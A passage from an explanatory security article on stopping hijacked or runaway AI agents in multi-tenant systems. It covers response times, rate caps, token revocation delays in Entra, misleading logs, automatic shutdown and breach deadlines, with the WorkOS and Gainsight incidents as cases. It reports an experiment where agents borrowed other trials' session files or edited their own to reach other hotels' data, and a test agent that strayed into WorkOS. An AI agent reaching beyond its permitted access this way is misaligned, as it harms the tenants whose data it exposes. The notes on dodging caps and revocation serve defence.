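Some part of the system must still be able to issue tokens for every tenant, and an attacker who takes over that part can reach them all. But it can be an ordinary program that contains no AI model and never reads guests' notes, so prompt injection can't hijack it. The program's own credential, if stolen, is still as dangerous as the pricing company's blueprint credential.

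Separate queries also take longer. In the hotel company's system, opening forty new database connections one after another would add about 26 seconds. Forty single-hotel queries on the largest table would take another 55 seconds with the application filter, or 7 with the query form used by the database version. The delay hardly matters for an overnight report, but to answer a waiting manager quickly, the program would need to run the queries in parallel or store the forty figures in advance.

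## How can a compromised agent be stopped once it is running?

Limiting an agent to one tenant reduces what an attacker can reach, but someone still has to stop the attack. The response time has four parts:

$$T = T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{revoke}} + T_{\text{effect}}$$

To stop a compromised agent, the vendor has to notice the attack, decide what to do and revoke the agent's credential. It then takes time for every service that accepts the credential to start refusing it.

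Suppose the booking vendor's 60-minute response consists of 40 minutes to notice the attack, 10 to decide, 2 to revoke access and 8 for the revocation to take effect. An attacker's AI agent making 50 requests a second would have all 10 million records after about 17 minutes, before anyone noticed. Even if the vendor noticed immediately, the remaining steps would take 20 minutes, which is longer than the attack. The vendor would have to shorten several steps or slow the agent down.

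Real intrusions can go unnoticed for weeks. Gainsight sells software for managing customer relationships, and many companies connect it to Salesforce. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reports that attackers had access to Salesforce customers' data through Gainsight's connections between 23 October and 19 November 2025.

### The WorkOS incident

WorkOS sells sign-in and user-management software to other software companies. In October 2026 an AI agent copied records from an internal WorkOS tool for looking up customers' accounts. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the agent came from a security researcher's test of ARTEX, the framework behind the ConnectWise attack. It wasn't a customer's hijacked agent, and the researcher hadn't meant it to reach WorkOS.

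The first confirmed access was on 25 October. On 30 October the agent retrieved records in bulk, and the retrieval had ended by the time WorkOS discovered it later that day, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system. WorkOS removed public access to the tool the same day and had revoked or replaced the credentials for connected services by 31 October. It therefore took about five days to detect the access and about one more to respond.

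WorkOS named four gaps in the tool's protection:

- Anyone on the internet could send requests to its programming interface.
- The interface accepted a predictable credential that WorkOS had intended only for developers' own machines.
- It had no rate limits.
- Monitoring did not detect the agent soon enough.

The first two gaps let the agent in, the third let it copy quickly, and the fourth let it continue for five days. WorkOS says controls in these areas would have mitigated or prevented the incident. A rate limit alone might not have helped much, since even one request a second adds up to 432,000 in five days.

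The tool combined data from WorkOS's sales and support systems, so one weak credential exposed contact details, account histories and excerpts from conversations with many customers. WorkOS found no evidence of access to its production services. The researcher confirmed deleting the data and said nobody else had received it.

### Capping rate and volume

In the 200-tenant example, a rate cap of 5 requests a second cuts the one-hour loss from 10 million records to 3.6 million. The cap also makes a faster response worthwhile again, because a vendor that responds in 30 minutes loses only 1.8 million.

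A volume cap instead limits the total number of records the agent can read. If the support agent normally reads up to 3,000 records an hour, the vendor could block it after 10,000. An attacker could then take at most 10,000 records in an hour, however fast the agent reads. But an attacker taking only one 200-record page from each tenant could still reach 50 tenants an hour, so the vendor should also cap the number of different tenants the agent can open.

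These caps can fail if the service counts each credential separately. An attacker with ten credentials for the shared agent gets back to 50 requests a second. Someone who has stolen an application's secret may be able to keep requesting new access tokens, each with a fresh allowance. Giving every tenant its own credential normally limits the damage, but it makes this problem worse if an attacker steals all 200, because each has its own allowance.

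The service can prevent this by counting all requests from the same application together, whichever credential they use. That is harder in a federated system, where an attacker can spread requests over several companies' services and stay below the cap at each one.

Caps also have to leave room for legitimate bursts, such as a month-end report. A mistake can block customers who have done nothing unusual. WorkOS's *Some API endpoints were erroneously rate-limited* describes a bug that made the company's rate limiter reject requests too early for about four and a half hours on 23 July 2025. Caps give little protection against an agent that can delete a database with one request.

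### Why revoked access may keep working

Disabling an account may not end its access immediately. A service that receives an Entra access token verifies the token's signature and reads the permissions from the token itself, without checking with Entra whether the account is still active. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), which presents research by the security company ERNW, says an attacker's existing access token can therefore keep working for up to 90 minutes. Cancelling the refresh tokens only prevents the attacker from getting new access tokens.

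OAuth has a standard way for a service to check a token's status, but Entra doesn't support it. Microsoft considers an extra check on every request too much overhead. It also tried shortening token lifetimes, but says this made its services less reliable and more annoying to use without removing the risk.

Its alternative is continuous access evaluation. When an administrator disables a user or resets a password, Entra notifies subscribed services, which then refuse tokens that would otherwise still be valid. ERNW measured how long this took for four Microsoft services. The table uses some of the documented delays to estimate how many of the booking vendor's 10 million records an attacker could copy, assuming the copying starts at the moment of revocation.

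| Situation | Delay after revocation | Loss at 50 requests a second | Loss at 5 requests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharePoint and Teams, most tests | 10–40 seconds | 100,000–400,000 | 10,000–40,000 |
| Exchange, slower tests | Up to 5 minutes | 3 million | 300,000 |
| Delay that Microsoft warns of | Up to 15 minutes | 9 million | 900,000 |
| No continuous access evaluation | Up to 90 minutes | 10 million | 5.4 million |

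The measured delays are only a rough guide, because the researchers tested each combination of service and event just three times. Rules based on network location took effect immediately in every test, since the service can detect directly where a request comes from. Changes to group membership or access policies can take up to a day, according to Microsoft, so removing a compromised account from a privileged group may not stop an attack in progress.

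Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. Of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens the researchers could inspect, 33 supported continuous access evaluation. Azure's storage and its store for passwords and keys showed no sign of support. Even where a service supports it, a program must request a revocable token to get one, and a thief with a stolen refresh token can request an ordinary one instead. The researchers found that Microsoft's own programs often request ordinary tokens too. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) argues that after four and a half years these programs should request revocable tokens whenever possible.

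Revocable tokens can also last up to 28 hours, because Microsoft relies on events to end them early. A thief who triggers none of those events can use a stolen token for longer. In ERNW's sample, 7 of the 33 services issued these long-lived tokens.

Software identities, which agents often use, have less protection than human users. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* limits support to requests sent to Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's main programming interface, and to applications a customer runs for its own business. It excludes managed identities, which Microsoft recommends for agents in production.

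Where the feature works, an administrator can mark an application's identity as compromised, and Entra then revokes its access. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) notes that this works only if the application has the right kind of token. In an undated test, michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* reports that a token kept working after the application's service principal was deleted. Microsoft lists deletion among the events that should revoke access, so the test may be out of date, but a company would do well to test its emergency procedure in advance.

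### Who can revoke what?

In a federated system, several organisations can each cut off part of an attacker's access.

| Organisation | What it can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | The application's access to the tenant's own data | The application's access to other tenants |
| Application publisher | The agent, and the credential it uses across tenants | Tokens already issued, and credentials the attacker has added inside tenants |
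| Identity provider | New tokens for every tenant it serves | Issued tokens, at services that don't receive revocation events |
| Data host | The application's requests to the host's service, for all customers | Access to other services |

The customer is often harmed first but has the least precise controls. Compass Security notes that a customer can't apply Entra's conditional access rules to another publisher's multi-tenant application, for instance to accept it only from the publisher's usual internet addresses. Location rules were the fastest control in ERNW's tests, but customers can't use them on these applications, which reach the most tenants. Customers can disable the application in their own tenant, but that also stops its legitimate work there.

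A data host can cut off an application for all its customers at once. Salesforce did this when it disconnected Klue Battlecards, and during the Gainsight incident it revoked every active token for Gainsight's applications.

An app's publisher may learn that a platform has revoked its access from the connection failures that follow. Gainsight's *Salesforce Connection Restoration* (2025) first reports unexplained connection failures at 03:53 UTC on 20 November and, 40 minutes later, attributes them to Salesforce's revocation. Gainsight also relied on Salesforce to identify the affected customers. Salesforce's first list had three customers and was later expanded, according to Gainsight's *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs Archive* (2025).

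New standards could help organisations warn one another sooner. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the Shared Signals Framework, which lets separate systems exchange security events. It also approved two companion standards that define the events, one for changes to a signed-in session and the other for changes to an account, such as a takeover. An identity provider could use them to alert the booking service within seconds to stop accepting an agent's session. Without such a message, the service may have only the account information it received when the agent signed in.

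Companies first tested their products against the final standards in October 2025, as OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) reports. A further document, meant to help different companies' products work together, was still unfinished in September 2026, when the working group decided to revise it and restart the review, according to OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

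The standards also work only between organisations that have connected their systems, and only if the service that receives a warning acts on it. Microsoft bases continuous access evaluation on one of these standards, but ERNW's researchers found no public way for another company's service to join, so the booking vendor couldn't subscribe to Entra's events directly.

### Why logs mislead

Each tenant's log shows only that tenant's part of an attack. Suppose the hijacked support agent copies all 200 tenants' records. One hotel's log would show 250 requests over 5 seconds, all from an agent it had approved. If the agent copied only one page from each tenant, the hotel would see a single request. The booking vendor, with all the logs, could see the agent moving from one customer to the next.

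When the agents belong to different companies, perhaps nobody has all the logs. Reid and colleagues describe how an injected instruction can spread between organisations while each one sees only what looks like a small local anomaly, such as one unexpected request. They suggest tagging data with its origin and keeping the tag as agents pass the data on, so that investigators can trace an attack to its source. The companies would have to agree on the tags and preserve them.

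Logs can also attribute requests to the wrong party. In the hotel experiment, Baig and colleagues found that some agents had used a session file belonging to another trial. The server identified callers by their session file, so it recorded those agents' requests under the other trial. Another agent's requests therefore made one Claude agent that had stayed within its limits appear to have obeyed a prompt injection.

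The researchers found the error by comparing request times. Each trial's own requests fell within a few minutes, and the borrowed file had produced requests outside that period. They argue that most production logs share this weakness. After a theft, when it matters most to know who acted, a log that identifies callers by their credentials will attribute the thief's requests to the credential's owner.

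Altered credentials were also difficult to detect. When twelve agents changed which hotel their session covered, the first detector looked for agents using a different session file and caught only five. The other seven had edited their existing file. A second detector found all twelve by checking which hotel the session covered at each request.

In the company's live system, the log records which tables a query read but not how the query filtered them. If an attacker makes the hotel group's agent read hotel 31's data instead of hotel 12's, the log entry looks the same as one for a legitimate request. A more useful log would record the task, the tenant the task was for and the tenant whose data the server returned. The system could then raise an alert when the two tenants differ.

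Stopping an attack can also destroy evidence. According to FINRA, Salesforce gave assurances that its activity logs survived the revocation of Gainsight's tokens. But a critic quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce, said that deleting the tokens also deleted the record of which users had granted Gainsight access. Investigators need that record to know where to look, so a company should save it before revoking anything, if saving it takes only seconds.

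WorkOS's logs showed what kind of software had attacked the company, but not who was running it. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published three days after the discovery, identified an AI-assisted attack framework and discussed the incident alongside real intrusions. The researcher running the software came forward only after reading the report. WorkOS and an outside forensics firm then matched the researcher's records with WorkOS's.

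### Should software shut agents down automatically?

A vendor that waits for a person to approve every shutdown will act too late to stop an attack that lasts 17 minutes. Automatic shutdown can be much faster, but it will sometimes cut off customers by mistake.

Suppose the booking vendor's detector raises a false alarm twice a month, and each one suspends the shared support agent for an hour. The 200 tenants would lose a combined 4,800 hours of service a year. If the agent has a 1% chance of compromise in a year, as in the earlier example, there would be about 2,400 false alarms for every real attack. Customers might accept these outages in a support agent, since people can do its work for an hour, but probably not in a service that checks guests in.

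Automatic defences do make such mistakes. Pingoru's *Degraded AuthKit Behavior* (2025) records that on 29 December 2025 WorkOS's protection against traffic floods stopped an attack but also caused errors for legitimate users, in an incident lasting 1 hour and 47 minutes. An attacker could also trigger a shutdown on purpose. A guest's note that makes the agent request too many records would be enough to cut off support for all 200 tenants.

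Some shutdowns are slow to reverse, even when they are correct. Microsoft says that after an administrator disables and re-enables a user, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. Salesforce began letting Gainsight's customers reconnect on 10 December 2025, three weeks after it revoked the tokens, and the last required package became available on 7 January. HubSpot, another service that Gainsight connects to, had also withdrawn Gainsight's application as a precaution, although nobody had seen suspicious activity there.

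Waiting would also have been risky, because the attackers had already had access for almost four weeks and Salesforce couldn't yet know which tokens were safe. A data host that suspects one token was stolen may have good reason to distrust all the others from the same publisher.

More precise controls make this choice easier. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) explains that GitHub's emergency switch used to revoke all of a user's credentials at once. Since August 2026, administrators have been able to revoke one type at a time and leave trusted credentials working.

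For the booking vendor, the best automatic response is probably to slow the agent down. As soon as the agent reads far more than usual, software could cut its limit from 50 requests a second to 5 and alert a person. A false alarm would then slow answers down rather than stop them. In a real attack, the agent could copy another 1.2 million records during the 20 minutes the vendor needs to decide, revoke the credential and wait for the revocation to take effect. At full speed, it could copy all 10 million. If an agent starts deleting databases, an immediate automatic stop is worth more false alarms, because even a few more requests could be disastrous.

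### Legal deadlines

Data protection law works on a much slower timetable. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that learns of a personal data breach must notify its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. This duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For guest records, that is normally the hotel. The booking vendor is a processor, which handles the data on the hotel's behalf. It must tell the hotel about a breach without undue delay, but the GDPR doesn't set a limit in hours.

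The attacker's agent could copy the whole booking system in 17 minutes, or about 260 times in 72 hours. The 72-hour period also begins when the organisation becomes aware of the breach rather than when the attack starts. WorkOS began notifying customers on 2 November 2026, three days after it discovered the agent and eight days after the agent's first access.

An early warning can prevent a second attack, even though these deadlines aren't meant to stop one in progress. The Drift thief copied the records and then searched them for passwords and keys, and a customer who replaces a key before the thief tries it loses nothing more. The four tenants with keys in their support tickets therefore need a warning within minutes or hours, even if the booking vendor doesn't yet know exactly what the attacker took. If the vendor first spends three days confirming the details, it may still meet its legal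 duties, but the attacker will have had three days to use the keys.
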